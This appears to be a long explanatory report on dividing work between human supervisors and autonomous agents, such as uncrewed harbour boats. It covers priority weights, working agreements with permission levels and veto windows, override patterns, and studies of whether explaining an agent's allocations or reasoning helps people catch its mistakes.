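People helped most with searching. When a vehicle had time to spare, the software planned its search only four waypoints ahead, because looking further took too much computing. A person could see a distant corner of the map that nobody had searched and send a vehicle there. Tracking depended on fast calculations about where vehicles and targets would be next, and the software already tracked targets 79 to 99 per cent of the time. Neutralising a target followed a simple procedure once a person had identified it as hostile, and a person had to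 approve the strike in both conditions.

The 50 per cent figure comes from only nine of the experiment's 31 participants, those who followed the instruction to review plans when prompted. Cummings and colleagues chose to analyse this group partly because it performed better than the other 22. The results therefore show what good collaborators can add, and the average for all 31 would presumably have been lower. Since the obedient operator never added a search unprompted, the benefit may also have come more from adding tasks to the plan than from improving the order of existing ones, so a harbour supervisor who could only move sliders might not get the same benefit.

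### What weights cannot express

A weighted score lets a high value on one criterion make up for a low value on another, so it is unsuitable for hard limits. Suppose South weighs urgency at 0.5, importance at 0.3 and fuel safety at 0.2. A distant emergency scores 1, 1 and 0, because South wouldn't have enough fuel to return, for a total of 0.8. A nearby task that scores 0.6, 0.6 and 1 totals only 0.68, so South sets off for the emergency and can't get back. A weight on fuel large enough to prevent this would also let small fuel savings outrank urgent work.

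The usual solution is to apply the limits first and score only the options that remain. The planner that Cummings and colleagues tested treated refuelling this way, as a constraint that no other goal could override. The ban on destroying targets in Clare and colleagues' experiment was weaker, because operators received it only as a chat message. The armed aircraft would attack only if the operator made destroying targets a priority and approved the launch. The three operators who broke the ban must have done both, and the software evidently did not stop them.

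Supervisors also need to see which limits the planner is applying. One participant in that experiment complained that the planner was not assigning tasks while some vehicles were "seemingly idle". There may have been a good reason, such as low fuel, but the participant couldn't tell. If the harbour's queue kept such a task visible with the note "South: not enough fuel to return", the supervisor could send North or correct an out-of-date fuel reading.

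Weights can also make a reasonable choice impossible to reach. Suppose the earlier example of the water sample and the hull also includes a channel survey, which scores 0.7 on urgency and 0.5 on importance. The survey is more important than the sample and more urgent than the hull, so a supervisor might well want to do it first as a compromise. But it ranks above the sample only when the weight on urgency is below 0.5, and above the hull only when that weight is above 0.6. No slider setting puts it first, so the supervisor needs a way to move a task by hand.

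People's preferences often don't fit a weighted sum. The first boat to reach a swimmer is worth far more than the second, for example, and a photograph of the hull is worth nothing once the repair has started. Clare and colleagues cite the designers of a US Air Force satellite scheduler, who argued that a formula written in advance can hardly capture everything a person considers. They also cite Hanson and colleagues, who found that people planning routes for uncrewed aircraft thought more about tactical goals than about numbers. This is a reason to let supervisors call a play such as "medical emergency", which sets the weights for them, and to keep the sliders for exceptions.

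Two supervisors may also disagree about the weights. Suppose the day supervisor gives urgency a weight of 0.7, which puts the sample well ahead, and the night supervisor gives it 0.4, which puts the hull well ahead. If the software averages these to 0.55, the sample scores 0.63 and the hull 0.635. The hull then goes first by a margin too small to mean anything, yet the display shows a single order that looks settled. Showing both orders side by side would reveal the disagreement, but the harbour would still need a rule for whose order the boats follow.

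## What is a working agreement, and how does it set who may do what?

The rules in a working agreement set, before the shift starts, whether South may abandon its survey and go to the swimmer without asking. A priority ranking can put the swimmer at the top of the harbour's list, but it doesn't cover that permission. With the rules agreed, the supervisor knows what the boats will do in routine cases and has more time for the cases that need a person.

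### From air traffic control to warships

Air traffic controllers have long used agreements like this among themselves. When an aircraft crosses from one unit's airspace into another's, responsibility for it must pass to the next controller. To avoid negotiating over every flight, the two units sign a *letter of agreement*, which sets out who handles which aircraft and how to hand them over. The control centre in Los Angeles and approach control in Tijuana had one in 1990, for example. Such a letter might require aircraft bound for Tijuana to cross the boundary at a certain point and below a certain altitude. The receiving controller can plan on this, and the two need to talk only about aircraft that can't comply.

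Dutch naval researchers proposed similar agreements between people and software. In *Adaptive Automation in a Naval Combat Management System*, Arciszewski, de Greef and van Delft (2009) worried that fewer people had to handle more information in more complex situations. These people could be overwhelmed in intense periods or fail to build up enough awareness of the situation. Adaptive automation can do more when people are busy and less when they aren't, but it might then take over a decision that people meant to keep. To prevent this, the researchers' working agreements let the user set lower and upper bounds on the automation in advance.

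In the harbour, the lower bound for reports of a person in the water might be "suggest a boat", and the upper bound might be "send a boat unless the supervisor objects". The software could move between the two as the supervisor's workload changed.

As de Greef and Arciszewski note in *Triggering Adaptive Automation in Naval Command and Control*, people delegate more control to computers as the computers become more capable. Bounds may therefore need revising when the software changes. Most research on adaptive automation had stayed in the laboratory, so de Greef, Arciszewski and Neerincx (2010), in *Adaptive Automation Based on an Object-Oriented Task Model*, set out to evaluate it in a realistic command setting. Their question was about adaptive automation as a whole, and working agreements are only one part of it.

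The designers of IMPACT's Task Manager then wrote up the working agreement as a *design pattern*, a reusable solution to a recurring problem, with notes on when to use it and its consequences. They recommended it wherever two parties must cooperate but make decisions in different ways. Software uses its models and sensor data to choose who should do a task, while the supervisor may know things that are in neither. An agreement lets the supervisor influence all of those choices without taking part in each one. The designers expected people to trust the software more if they could predict its behavior from rules they could read. More trust would be an improvement only if the rules were good and the software followed them.

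### What goes into an agreement

A usable rule has five parts: the type of task, the conditions under which it applies, the permission level, what the agent must report, and who may change the rule. The harbour's agreement might begin with these four rules.

| Task type | Condition | Permission | What the boat reports | Who may change the rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| End a search for a person in the water | Always | Human only | Area searched so far | Harbour master |
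| Work within 50 metres of a crewed ship | Always | Ask first | Proposed route and closest distance | Harbour master |
| Leave a survey to check a report of a person in the water | Enough fuel to return | Act unless vetoed within 20 seconds | New destination, arrival time, and the survey it is leaving | Supervisor, between shifts |
| Inspect a buoy | Daylight | Act and report | Start, finish and result | Supervisor, at any time |

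Under "human only", a boat can supply information but a person makes the decision. The other three levels differ in what happens if the supervisor doesn't respond. If the supervisor is on the phone for a minute, a boat that wants to photograph the damaged hull of a crewed ship stays where it is, because "ask first" requires approval. South leaves its survey for the swimmer after 20 seconds, because "act unless vetoed" lets it go ahead if the supervisor hasn't objected by then. A boat that inspects a buoy in daylight doesn't need an answer.

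The right level therefore depends on which mistake would do more harm. South would lose the harbour part of a survey by going to a false alarm, but the swimmer may drown if South waits for a supervisor who is on the phone. For the photograph, waiting is safer because the hull isn't urgent and a collision with a crewed ship would be serious.

A veto also works only if the supervisor has time to use it. If no alarm sounds, a supervisor who checks the queue once a minute has a one-in-three chance of looking during a 20-second window. Even then, the supervisor has to understand the proposal and decide. A 60-second window would always include a check, but it would add a minute to a six-minute trip to a swimmer. An alarm would probably be better than a longer window here, unless it also sounds for every buoy inspection.

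The agent has to be able to check the condition. "Enough fuel to return" is fairly easy to check, but a boat might be unable to tell from its camera whether a ship has a crew aboard. The agreement should specify what the agent does when it can't tell. In this case the boat should probably treat the ship as crewed and ask its supervisor.

### When rules conflict, or no rule applies

Suppose the person in the water is beside a moored ferry with its crew aboard. South may leave its survey unless the supervisor vetoes it, but must ask before working within 50 metres of the ferry. If the supervisor doesn't respond, South may go to the person under the first rule but must stay away under the second.

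Designers could always apply the strictest rule. South would then never do anything a rule forbids, but the swimmer would have to wait until the supervisor got off the phone. Designers could instead apply the more specific rule, which works when one rule is an exception to another, as with "buoys" and "buoys in the shipping lane". That doesn't help here, because neither "person in the water" nor "near a crewed ship" is a special case of the other.

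A third possibility is to rank the rules, for example by putting rescues above safe distances. This gives a clear answer, but someone has to consider each pair of rules that might apply together. Four rules make 6 pairs, and twenty make 190. Software could search for pairs that overlap and set different permissions, so people would only have to settle those.

Sometimes an agent can obey both rules for a while. South could set off for the ferry after 20 seconds, ask on the way for permission to go closer, and stop 50 metres short if it has no answer. The supervisor would have the six-minute trip to reply. Splitting the task like this is often better than choosing one rule over the other, because travelling to the ferry and going closer than 50 metres carry different risks.

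The agreement also has gaps. The buoy rule covers only daylight, but the buoy in the original list is dark, so the harbour may well want someone to inspect it at night. The simplest default for anything without a rule is "ask first". But if the supervisor never answers, the boat could wait all night, so the default needs a time limit and a second person to ask. A default of "act and report" would avoid the waiting but give the boats the most freedom in the cases nobody had thought about.

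A default doesn't help when the software applies the wrong rule. If a message about an overturned kayak enters the queue as "drifting object", the boats will follow the permission for drifting objects, and the display will show that they followed it correctly. The supervisor can catch the mistake only by comparing the task type with the original message.

Rules for individual agents can also produce a bad result for the team. North and South may each have permission to leave a survey to go to the swimmer. If both go, they have followed the rules but interrupted two surveys when only one boat was needed. Adding the condition "no other boat is going" would not fully prevent this, because both boats could check at the same moment and find that no other boat is going. Each boat would have to claim the task in the shared queue before it moved, and the queue would have to accept only one claim.

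### Who may change the rules

The Dutch naval researchers wanted the user to set the bounds, and in early descriptions of IMPACT, users also established the working agreements. But in the 2018 Task Manager, the developers had fixed the settings, and operators could not yet edit them, though this was planned. A supervisor whose agent kept taking the wrong kind of task would have had to correct each assignment by hand or ask the developers for a new version.

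Letting supervisors change every rule has risks. A night supervisor who is tired of answering questions could set every task to "act and report", and the day supervisor might not notice, so the harbour's table has a column for who may change each rule. The activity log should also record each change. Otherwise an investigator couldn't tell whether a boat broke the rules or followed ones that someone had just loosened.

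This becomes harder when more people are involved. *Designing Adjustable Work Agreements for Hybrid Intelligent Disaster Management* (2021), a student thesis, models agreements between a first responder, a team leader and an AI agent. The agreements cover whom to involve when changing weather threatens the responder's safety, what type of notification to use, and whether a robot should take over the responder's task. Thirteen professional firefighters and eleven researchers contributed to the thesis, which concludes that tailoring notifications and the agent's behaviour in this way is likely to improve team performance. It simulated the exchanges in software, so the conclusion needs testing in the field, where a responder may have no time to read a notification.

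Supervisors also need a way to set the whole agreement aside. The IMPACT designers described this as a separate pattern, *ultimate override*. When the operator takes certain actions, the software doesn't negotiate and no working agreement applies. The designers intended it for cases where the person is legally responsible or the software's models aren't good enough. They thought it might make people more willing to use automation, but warned that it could also lead people to trust automation too little.

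An override needs a clear end as well as a clear beginning. Suppose the supervisor takes over South to steer it round a wreck and then turns to another task. South's permissions don't apply until the supervisor gives control back, so South might not respond to the next report of a swimmer. The display should show that South is under manual control for as long as the override lasts.

### Plays and team design patterns

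A play also puts a division of labour in writing, but for a whole plan instead of a type of task. A "person in the water" play for the harbour might send South to the reported position, have North search down-current, and leave the supervisor to call the coastguard. The supervisor authorises all of it with one command. Plays can include a checklist, as in NASA's diversion study. If nobody calls the play, the boats can do only what the working agreement permits.

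*Designing by Degree* (van Tuijn, van Dijk and colleagues, 2026) describes a level of automation called *play delegation*, in which software, rather than the supervisor, picks the most suitable play from a prepared set. The software works within goals and constraints that a person has defined. Under an "act unless vetoed" rule, the person has a limited time to reject the choice.

Van Tuijn and colleagues at TNO, a Dutch research organisation, use the example of a naval surveillance mission with several uncrewed boats. They started from an eight-level scale developed at NASA and gave each level a name. The levels range from "human", where people do everything, to "mission delegation", where a person sets the mission and then has no further contact with the automation. The scale divides each decision into four steps: observing, interpreting, deciding and acting.

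They used the scale to write *team design patterns*, templates that show how people and automation share a job, what each must be able to do, and the expected advantages and disadvantages. One pattern used *task delegation*, in which software proposes tasks and a person selects one. Another used *goal delegation*, in which a person sets goals and software generates tasks and starts the best one. The person can intervene only after the task has begun.

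The researchers built an interface for each pattern and showed both to two naval operations experts, in a scenario that went from low urgency to an acute threat. Neither pattern was clearly better throughout, so the researchers wrote a mixed one, in which the software gathers and interprets information largely by itself but offers a ranked list of actions for a person to choose from. The software carries out routine manoeuvres automatically, such as keeping the boats clear of one another, but needs human approval for safety-critical or escalatory actions.

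Two more experts reviewed the mixed pattern, and van Tuijn and colleagues concluded that patterns of this kind best reflect operational, regulatory and technological realities. The opinions of four experts are a good reason to develop the pattern further, but they don't show that it leads to better decisions. The researchers list *mode confusion* as a risk, meaning that operators may misunderstand who is in control. For example, an operator who knows that the boats automatically avoid one another might assume that they do the same for a fishing boat.

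A more serious problem is that, in the detailed version of the pattern, "human approval" lets the software carry out a safety-critical action either after a person approves it or after a visible veto timer runs out. Task delegation has the same provision, although the scale classes it as keeping the person in the loop. The harbour would call this "act unless vetoed" rather than "ask first". Designers can lock a critical task to this mode so that nobody can switch it to automatic during the mission, but the lock doesn't guarantee that a person has approved the action. A harbour buying such a system would want to know whether the timer keeps running while the supervisor is on the phone. People who set permissions for today's AI agents should likewise check whether any setting called "approval" lets the agent act when nobody responds.

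### Agreed roles against case-by-case delegation

The best evidence on dividing work in advance comes from the experiment in which 24 people used the 2019 Task Manager. Frost and colleagues drew their usability ratings from it, but its main purpose was to compare two ways of organising a team. In the *operator-driven* structure, the participant supervised a teammate and delegated tasks case by case. In the *role-driven* structure, the two had roles agreed in advance and took the tasks that went with those roles.

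Each participant completed four 30-minute trials of the simulated base defence mission, one for each combination of the two structures and two levels of complexity. The experiment therefore compared structures and levels of complexity within the same people, but compared human and autonomous teammates between two groups of twelve.

Teams performed better on every measure when they had agreed roles, and their workload was lower. Performance did not differ between teams with human teammates and teams with autonomous ones. But human pairs communicated more, and participants rated human teammates higher for trust and reliability.

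With twelve people in each group, the experiment could have missed a moderate difference in performance, so it does not show that the autonomous teammate was as good as a person. Participants may have trusted the software less because they judged it fairly, because they were prejudiced against it, or because they heard so little from it. The last explanation would fit the experiment's conclusion that interfaces need to support interaction between teammates and make the autonomous one more transparent.

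The advantage of agreed roles is more convincing, since everyone tried both structures, but it has at least two possible causes. People could predict what their teammate would do, and they no longer spent time handing out tasks. To separate these causes, an experimenter could add a third condition in which software assigns each task at random, so that participants wouldn't have to delegate but couldn't predict the assignments. If they did as well as with agreed roles, the benefit would come from having less to do, and a harbour could get it from any automatic allocation, whether or not the supervisor could read its rules.

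The roles in the experiment were also broader than the rules in the harbour's table. A role gives a teammate a whole class of work, while a permission level can still require the teammate to ask each time. An agreement made up mostly of "ask first" rules might cause as many interruptions as case-by-case delegation, and so lose much of the advantage.

### When the rules meet a case nobody foresaw

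Roles agreed in advance may fit only the situations people foresaw. Gao, Cummings and Solovey (2015) found some evidence of this. Teams whose members had fixed functions performed better overall, as in the base defence experiment, but teams without fixed functions were more robust when the arrival of tasks was uncertain. Clear responsibilities reduce the need to coordinate, but they make it difficult to shift work when one member becomes a bottleneck. For example, if South handles all emergencies and North handles all inspections, South must help two swimmers who are in trouble at the same time, even if North is only photographing a hull.

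In *Application of Human-Autonomy Teaming (HAT) Patterns to Reduced Crew Operations (RCO)*, NASA researchers Shively, Brandt and colleagues drew up a pattern for airliners with one pilot on board. They started with a fuel leak scenario, in which the pilot hands control of the fuel system to an onboard agent and a dispatcher on the ground has other software plan a diversion. The pilot and the dispatcher agree on the plan, and the onboard agent clears it with air traffic control. The researchers diagrammed the people, agents and tools, with links showing who supervises, cooperates with or only informs whom.

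Shively and colleagues then tried the diagram on other cases. A thunderstorm needed only small changes, such as the pilot talking to air traffic control directly. In the third case, a pilot turns the aircraft towards the White House, less than 30 seconds away. The onboard agent warns the pilot, takes away the controls when the pilot does not correct course, and steers the aircraft back. The agent is now supervising the pilot, but the diagram showed this reversal only as a subtle change to one link. They concluded that the pattern needed to show authority explicitly, and that complex situations might require a family of patterns.

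This was an exercise on paper, but it shows a weakness in the harbour's agreement too. Every exception goes to the supervisor, which does not help if the supervisor has collapsed or is the one making the mistake. In the NASA scenario, the dispatcher could give control back to the pilot, so the software did not have final authority. The harbour would similarly need a second person who can answer the boats' questions and overrule the supervisor.

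Airlines have much experience combining fixed rules with exceptions. Shively, Lachter and colleagues, in *Crew Resource Management for Automated Teammates (CRM-A)*, point out that pilots who have never met can form a crew at short notice because they have trained on the same standard procedures. Yet in a good crew, the division of tasks "is not absolute". Normally one pilot flies and the other talks to air traffic control, but in an emergency the captain may give both jobs to the first officer to be free to run a checklist or work on a new destination.

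Another routine keeps such a change from causing confusion. A pilot announces an action before taking it, a colleague checks that it fits the crew's current goals, and both watch whether it has the intended result. The boats could follow a similar procedure. If South has two emergencies, North could offer to take one by showing the proposed change in the queue, with the reason and 20 seconds for a veto. The supervisor would then know how the boats planned to divide the rescues, even if they had not foreseen two swimmers needing help.

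## How can an interface explain why a task went to a person or to an agent?

When North offers to take one of South's two emergencies, the supervisor has 20 seconds to judge the reason shown on the screen. "South is busy" explains why South needs help, but not why North should go instead of the harbour's own lifeboat crew, which may be what the supervisor wants to know.

Supervisors can ask at least three questions about an allocation:

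- *Why this task now?* The answer is in the priority ranking, including any weights behind it.
- *Why this agent?* The answer is in facts about whoever got the task, such as permission, skill, position and workload.
- *Why not another?* The answer has to compare the allocation with the one the supervisor had in mind, which might give the task to a person.

Level 2 of the SAT model covers an agent's reasoning, but an agent can display a lot of reasoning without explaining why it was given the task. For example, "South has enough fuel and a working camera" explains why South can photograph the hull, but not why South was chosen over North if North has both too.

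### Showing what would have been worse

A *contrastive explanation* shows what would have been worse if the task had gone elsewhere. Suppose the harbour has three tasks, and each boat needs the following number of minutes for each one, regardless of what else it does.

| | Inspect buoy | Collect sample | Photograph hull |
|---|---|---|---|
| North | 20 | 15 | 30 |
| South | 35 | 20 | 10 |

Software that minimises total boat time gives North the buoy (20 minutes) and the sample (15 minutes), and South the hull (10 minutes), for a total of 45 minutes. The supervisor sees that North has two tasks and asks why South didn't get the sample. The display could show: "The sample would take South 20 minutes and North 15. Giving it to South would raise total boat time from 45 to 50 minutes."

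The supervisor might still be right to move the sample. Under the software's plan, North finishes after 35 minutes. If the sample were moved, North would finish after 20 minutes and South after 30, so all three jobs would be done five minutes earlier. The explanation is correct about total boat time, but that is the wrong measure if everything has to be finished before the tide turns. The explanation should therefore always name the measure it uses.

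*Why didn't you allocate this task to them?* (Zahedi, Sengupta and Kambhampati, 2020) develops contrastive explanations for teams of people who would each prefer to do less work. A central program, given how much effort each task takes each person and how each allocation affects the team's performance, simulates a negotiation. The program makes the first offer, and if anyone rejects it, the members take turns proposing whichever remaining allocation requires the least effort from them. To find the offer that everyone would accept, the program works backwards from the last possible offer, checking at each step whether anyone would do better by waiting for a later offer. Zahedi and colleagues call the result fair because no member could get an allocation requiring less effort from them that the others would accept, though members may still have different amounts of work.

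Team members have only a rough idea of each other's costs, so one of them may still object and propose a different allocation. The method assumes that people consider moving only one task at a time. With two people and five tasks, they would consider 5 alternatives out of 32 possible allocations. The program restarts the negotiation from the objector's proposal, using everyone's true costs, and shows how it would end. The objector sees that they would have at least as much work as in the original allocation, and learns only as much about their colleagues' costs as the explanation requires.

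In the user study, 38 students imagined being a sous-chef who shares three tasks with a chef, and a senior student who shares a five-task class project with a junior one. Most judged the program's allocations fair. Those who preferred an alternative rated three explanations from 1 to 5. The first was only a statement that the others wouldn't accept the change and that it might not improve performance, the second listed the costs of every allocation, and the third showed the negotiation.

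| Explanation | Cooking: understandable | Cooking: convincing | Project: understandable | Project: convincing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bare statement | 4.5 | 2.33 | 4.4 | 2.8 |
| All costs | 4.3 | 4 | 4.2 | 3.4 |
| Negotiation | 4.5 | 4 | 3.8 | 4.4 |

With three tasks, the negotiation was no more convincing than the full list of costs. With five tasks, the list was much longer and the negotiation was more convincing, but it was also the hardest of the three explanations to understand. Another 40 students considered how to divide the writing of a paper. Those who objected saw only the negotiation, and found it understandable and moderately convincing.

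These ratings come from the minority who objected, and nobody had to do the tasks. The program also divided work only among people, so supervisors of software agents might react differently. A simulation by the same researchers suggests that people who underestimate how hard a task would be for a colleague need explanations most. They tended to object more, and rebutting them took more steps. The same would presumably apply to a supervisor who underestimates how hard a task is for a boat.

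A bigger concern for supervisors is that the program can rebut any counter-proposal. Zahedi and colleagues argue that such a rebuttal must always exist, but their argument assumes the program's cost figures are correct. If the harbour's software still lists North as low on fuel after a crew has refuelled it, the software could produce a convincing argument against a supervisor who is right. The display should let the supervisor correct the fuel level and run the comparison again.

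### Tying the reason to the actual rule

The negotiation program builds its explanation from the same kind of calculation that produced the allocation. Other software might instead compose a reason afterwards. Suppose the harbour's rule gives the hull to South because it has been idle longest, and a separate program writes "South is nearest" because that is true and sounds sensible. The supervisor will now expect the nearest boat to get the next task. If the allocation is bad, the supervisor may check the boats' positions for an error, though correcting them would not change the allocation.

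Designers can avoid this by generating the reason from the score itself. Verhagen (2026), in *Transparent and Explainable Agents for Human-Agent Teaming*, did this in a simulated firefighting task. An agent calculated how morally sensitive each decision was, on a scale from 0 to 6, and gave the decision to a person if the score exceeded a threshold. When the choice was between putting out a fire and evacuating victims first, the formula was

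score = 2.20 + 0.31 × (number of victims) + (smoke) + (fire source)

The smoke term is 0 if smoke is spreading fast, −0.41 if it is spreading at normal speed and −2.22 if it is spreading slowly. The source term is 1.73 if nobody has found the source of the fire, and 0 otherwise.

With three victims, fast smoke and an unknown source, the score is 2.20 + 0.93 + 1.73 = 4.86. One version of the agent had a threshold of 3.5, so it would give this decision to the person, while a more autonomous version with a threshold of 5.0 would keep it. If the source were known, the score would be 3.13 and both versions would keep the decision. So if a person asked the first version "Why did I get this?", it could answer directly from the formula: "The score is 4.86 and my limit is 3.5. If we knew the source of the fire, I would decide."

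The experiment compared other explanations and did not test this wording. All 72 participants worked with both versions of the agent, saw the scores, and could take decisions back. One group also saw how much each fact had raised or lowered the score. Another saw the possible consequences of each choice, which Verhagen had written by hand before the study. A third group saw neither.

People who saw the consequences took decisions back from the agent more often. People who saw the breakdown of the score overrode the agent about as often as those who saw neither. The breakdown explains why the agent allocated the decision. The consequences weren't part of that calculation, but they help a person judge whether they want to make the decision themselves. An interface could show both if it labels them clearly. Otherwise someone who reads a warning about a blocked exit may assume that the risk was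 part of the score.

Neither explanation had a significant effect on trust or on the study's overall measure of human control. Only 53 per cent of participants noticed that the two versions divided decisions differently, although one gave people 71 per cent of the decisions and the other 19 per cent. Explaining each allocation apparently doesn't make the overall pattern obvious. A running count, such as "the agent kept 8 of the last 10 decisions", might show the pattern better.

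Designers can test a stated reason by changing the fact it mentions and running the allocation again. If the harbour display gives "South is nearest" as the reason, a tester can make North the nearest in a copy of the system and change nothing else. If South still gets the task, its position did not decide the allocation by itself. South might have had two reasons that were each sufficient, such as being nearest and having been idle longest, so the tester should also change both together. The test requires an activity log that stores the inputs, weights and rule version at the time of the allocation, because the boats will have moved since.

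A reason can pass this test and still be poor. Verhagen's formulas came from a survey in which 54 people rated how sensitive various situations were. The agent could apply a formula faithfully and get a result that experienced firefighters would disagree with.

### Better understanding without better teamwork

Even an accurate reason may not help people work with agents. In *I'm Afraid I Can't Do That, Dave*, Schadd, Schoonderwoerd and colleagues (2022) tested this at TNO with teams that could reassign tasks as they worked. One simulated task was to search a damaged ship and repair what the team found, and the other was to rescue people from collapsed buildings.

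On the ship, an agent with nothing left to do accepts any request to take over a repair. A busy agent declines if the requester is better at the repair, the repair is too far away, or the agent has many more tasks waiting than the requester. A person who gets an unexplained refusal can't tell which reason applies, and may wrongly conclude that the agent is bad at the job.

Schadd and colleagues first ran the ship search with five agents and no people, 100 times at each of two levels of difficulty. The agents had perfect knowledge of each other's skills. Teams that reassigned tasks by skill took 46 per cent less time on easy searches than teams that never reassigned them, and 43 per cent less on difficult ones. When agents also considered distance and workload, the reductions were smaller, at 42 and 34 per cent. The researchers suggest that the limits they set for distance and workload may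 not have suited the task.

The main study had usable data from 36 of its 44 participants. Each worked with two agents on the ship search and two others on the rescue. The agents explained their requests and replies in only one of the two tasks. After four scenarios of increasing difficulty, participants answered questions that measured their *mental model*, their working idea of what an agent can do and how it will behave.

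Explanations improved one of the three mental-model scores. Participants who saw explanations were better at predicting when an agent would make, accept or decline a request (0.74, compared with 0.59 without explanations, where 1 is a perfect score; p = .03). They also gave more valid reasons for reassigning tasks, an average of 7.67 compared with 4.67. But they were no better at choosing the best agent for a task or the best task for an agent. Participants without explanations made worse predictions but were about as confident in them, with no significant difference in certainty.

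Schadd and colleagues conclude that explanations did not improve team performance, but their evidence is weak because it comes only from questionnaires, in which participants rated the teamwork as equally smooth with and without explanations. The researchers also logged what happened during the tasks but report no performance results from those logs, so we don't know whether teams with explanations finished sooner. Participants rated their mental effort slightly lower with explanations (10.96 against 11.59), but it is unclear whether the difference is significant, because the article's statistics table lists it as significant (p = .012) and its text describes it as not significant.

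If performance really didn't improve, one reason may be that participants could watch the agents throughout, so they could often see who was free instead of predicting it. Another possible reason is that they could finish the ship search without reassigning anything, although the rescue did require them to work together.

People may also have learned things that mattered little for performance. Explanations made them mention workload about twice as often but didn't improve their knowledge of who was good at what. In the agent-only trial, most of the time saved came from matching tasks to skills, and agents that considered workload and distance were slower than those that considered only skill.

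People may instead have skipped the explanations when they were busy. *Moral Decision Making in Human-Agent Teams* reports that experts made little use of explanations during a simulated task, possibly because of time pressure or too much trust in the agent, though they called them useful afterwards. A follow-up to the TNO study could hide the agents' activity from participants, record which explanations they open, and measure how long each team takes. If explanations then saved time, they most likely seemed not to help before because participants could always see what the agents were doing.

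### Work that needs no explanation

Dettling, Hamouche and colleagues (2026), in *Avoiding Black Box Problems by Assigning an Active Role to Humans*, doubt that explanations alone are enough, because a supervisor who only approves or rejects an agent's proposals remains passive, however well the agent explains them. They propose dividing the work among many small agents, or *interpretable primitives*, each simple enough for people to understand without an explanation. Wahde and Virgolin introduced the idea in 2021. The person sets the strategy and priorities and chooses which primitives to use, and the primitives carry out the steps.

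Dettling and colleagues use three criteria for a good primitive. Its name should make its purpose clear, people should be able to follow how it turns inputs into a result, and it should be a complete step of manageable size. To find primitives, designers break a job into goals, tasks and subtasks. They rate the smallest subtasks first and move up a level whenever one rates poorly, until they find units that rate highly on all three criteria.

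One example is a railway controller dealing with a blocked line. "Select the best rerouting strategy" is a poor primitive because it combines several actions and trade-offs. "Identify trains affected by the disruption" is a better one when it specifies a place and period. A train is affected if its planned route passes that place during that period, and a controller can check this against the timetable.

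The harbour could allocate each task in three such steps: list the boats with enough fuel, sort them by the minutes they need, and give the task to the one that needs the fewest. For the buoy, the sample and the hull, this produces the same allocation as minimising total boat time. The supervisor can see from the sorted list why North got the sample.

The simple steps work less well when doing one task changes how long another takes. Suppose South could collect the sample on its way to the hull for only 5 extra minutes. Giving it both tasks would reduce the total from 45 minutes to 35, but a list sorted for the sample alone would still put North first. A person could check all 8 ways to allocate three tasks between two boats, but with ten tasks and four boats there are more than a million. Software can search those for the lowest total time, but the supervisor would probably need a contrastive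 explanation to understand the result.

Primitives also leave the difficult trade-offs to the supervisor. This keeps the supervisor active but may be too much work when tasks arrive quickly. The base defence experiment suggests this risk, because case-by-case delegation led to a higher workload. Dettling and colleagues include the risk of overload in their criteria, but they have not yet built or tested any primitives. They plan to evaluate the system's performance and whether people accept it. They should also measure how often supervisors notice a wrong allocation, because a step that is easy to read can still use an out-of-date fuel level.

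## Does seeing an agent's plan and reasoning help people catch its mistakes?

A supervisor who knows that a crew has refuelled North can catch a bad allocation based on North's old fuel level, but only if the display shows that the software used the old level. Researchers have tested this by planting errors in an agent's suggestions and varying how much of its plan and reasoning people can see. A short reason usually helps when people have other information to compare it with. Adding more detail has helped in some experiments and cancelled most of the benefit in another.

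Chan (2017), in *Agent Transparency for Intelligent Target Identification*, writes that a supervisor on the loop has to evaluate the agent's decisions, diagnose problems, and know when to reject a wrong decision. This is calibrated reliance, so an experiment has to count both the wrong suggestions people reject and the right ones they accept.

### Choosing between two plans

In *Intelligent Agent Transparency in Human–Agent Teaming for Multi-UxV Management* (Mercado, Rupp and colleagues, 2016), people directed a mixed team of uncrewed vehicles in an experiment. For each mission, such as investigating an unknown craft near a naval base, an agent proposed two plans and marked one as its first choice. The plans differed in their vehicles, routes and sensors. Messages from command sometimes contained new intelligence, or a statement of what the commander wanted, that the agent had not taken into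 account, so its first choice was wrong in three of every eight missions.

Each participant completed eight missions at each of three levels of transparency, which followed the SAT model. The first level showed the plan, the second added the agent's reasoning, and the third added projected outcomes and uncertainty. A participant who always accepted the agent's first choice without checking it would have been right in 15 of the 24 missions.

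People accepted more of the agent's correct first choices and rejected more of its wrong ones when they could see its reasoning than when they saw only its plan. Extra caution alone would have made them reject more of the correct plans too, so the reasoning apparently helped them tell good plans from bad ones. Performance, trust and usability ratings rose with transparency, but workload and response time did not.

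Mercado and colleagues point out that earlier studies had found similar benefits only alongside more work and slower responses. NASA's diversion planner also slowed people down when it showed its weights. The task may explain the difference, since choosing between two finished plans leaves people less to explore than a ranked list of airports with sliders does.

The third level combined projections with uncertainty, so the experiment couldn't separate their effects. A follow-up, *The IMPACT of Agent Transparency on Human Performance* (Stowers, Kasdaglis and colleagues, 2020), separated them using a similar base defence task. One condition showed only the agent's plan and reasoning, a second added projected outcomes, and a third added projected outcomes and uncertainty. People made better decisions in both conditions with projections, but it remained unclear whether adding uncertainty helped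 further. The researchers had also redesigned the display to show projections as a line graph of factors such as time to target and fuel use, so part of the benefit could have come from the graph. On this evidence, a harbour display could reasonably include South's arrival time, but the case for adding its margin of error is weaker.

People could catch the agent's mistakes in Mercado and colleagues' experiment by reading its reasoning because they had information the agent lacked, like the supervisor who knows about the refuelling. But if the harbour software's chart puts a sandbank in the wrong place, the reason "South has a clear route" looks fine to anyone who relies on the same chart. Showing an agent's reasoning can reveal what it has left out, but may do little to help supervisors catch errors they cannot check independently.

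### One reason helped, but a time stamp undid most of the benefit

*Agent Reasoning Transparency* (Wright, Chen and colleagues, 2017) tested this with a simulated convoy of three vehicles. As the convoy approached a possible danger, an agent called RoboLeader suggested a detour, and the participant accepted or rejected it. Over three missions the agent made 18 suggestions, 6 of them wrong. Icons on the map marked possible dangers on the planned route, and a commander sent messages confirming whether each danger was real or had cleared. Participants could therefore have chosen every route correctly without the agent. They also had to watch camera feeds for threats and answer questions from command.

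The first experiment had three groups of 20. One group saw only the suggestion to change route. Another also saw the reason, such as a possible roadside bomb. The last group saw the reason and how many hours ago the agent had received the report. The percentages in the table come from each group's average number of errors.

| What the agent showed | Wrong suggestions rejected | Right suggestions accepted | Trust (scale of 12 to 84) |
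|---|---|---|---|
| Suggestion only | 46% | 93% | 58.6 |
| Suggestion and reason | 81% | 91% | 54.4 |
| Suggestion, reason and age of report | 56% | 94% | 61.6 |

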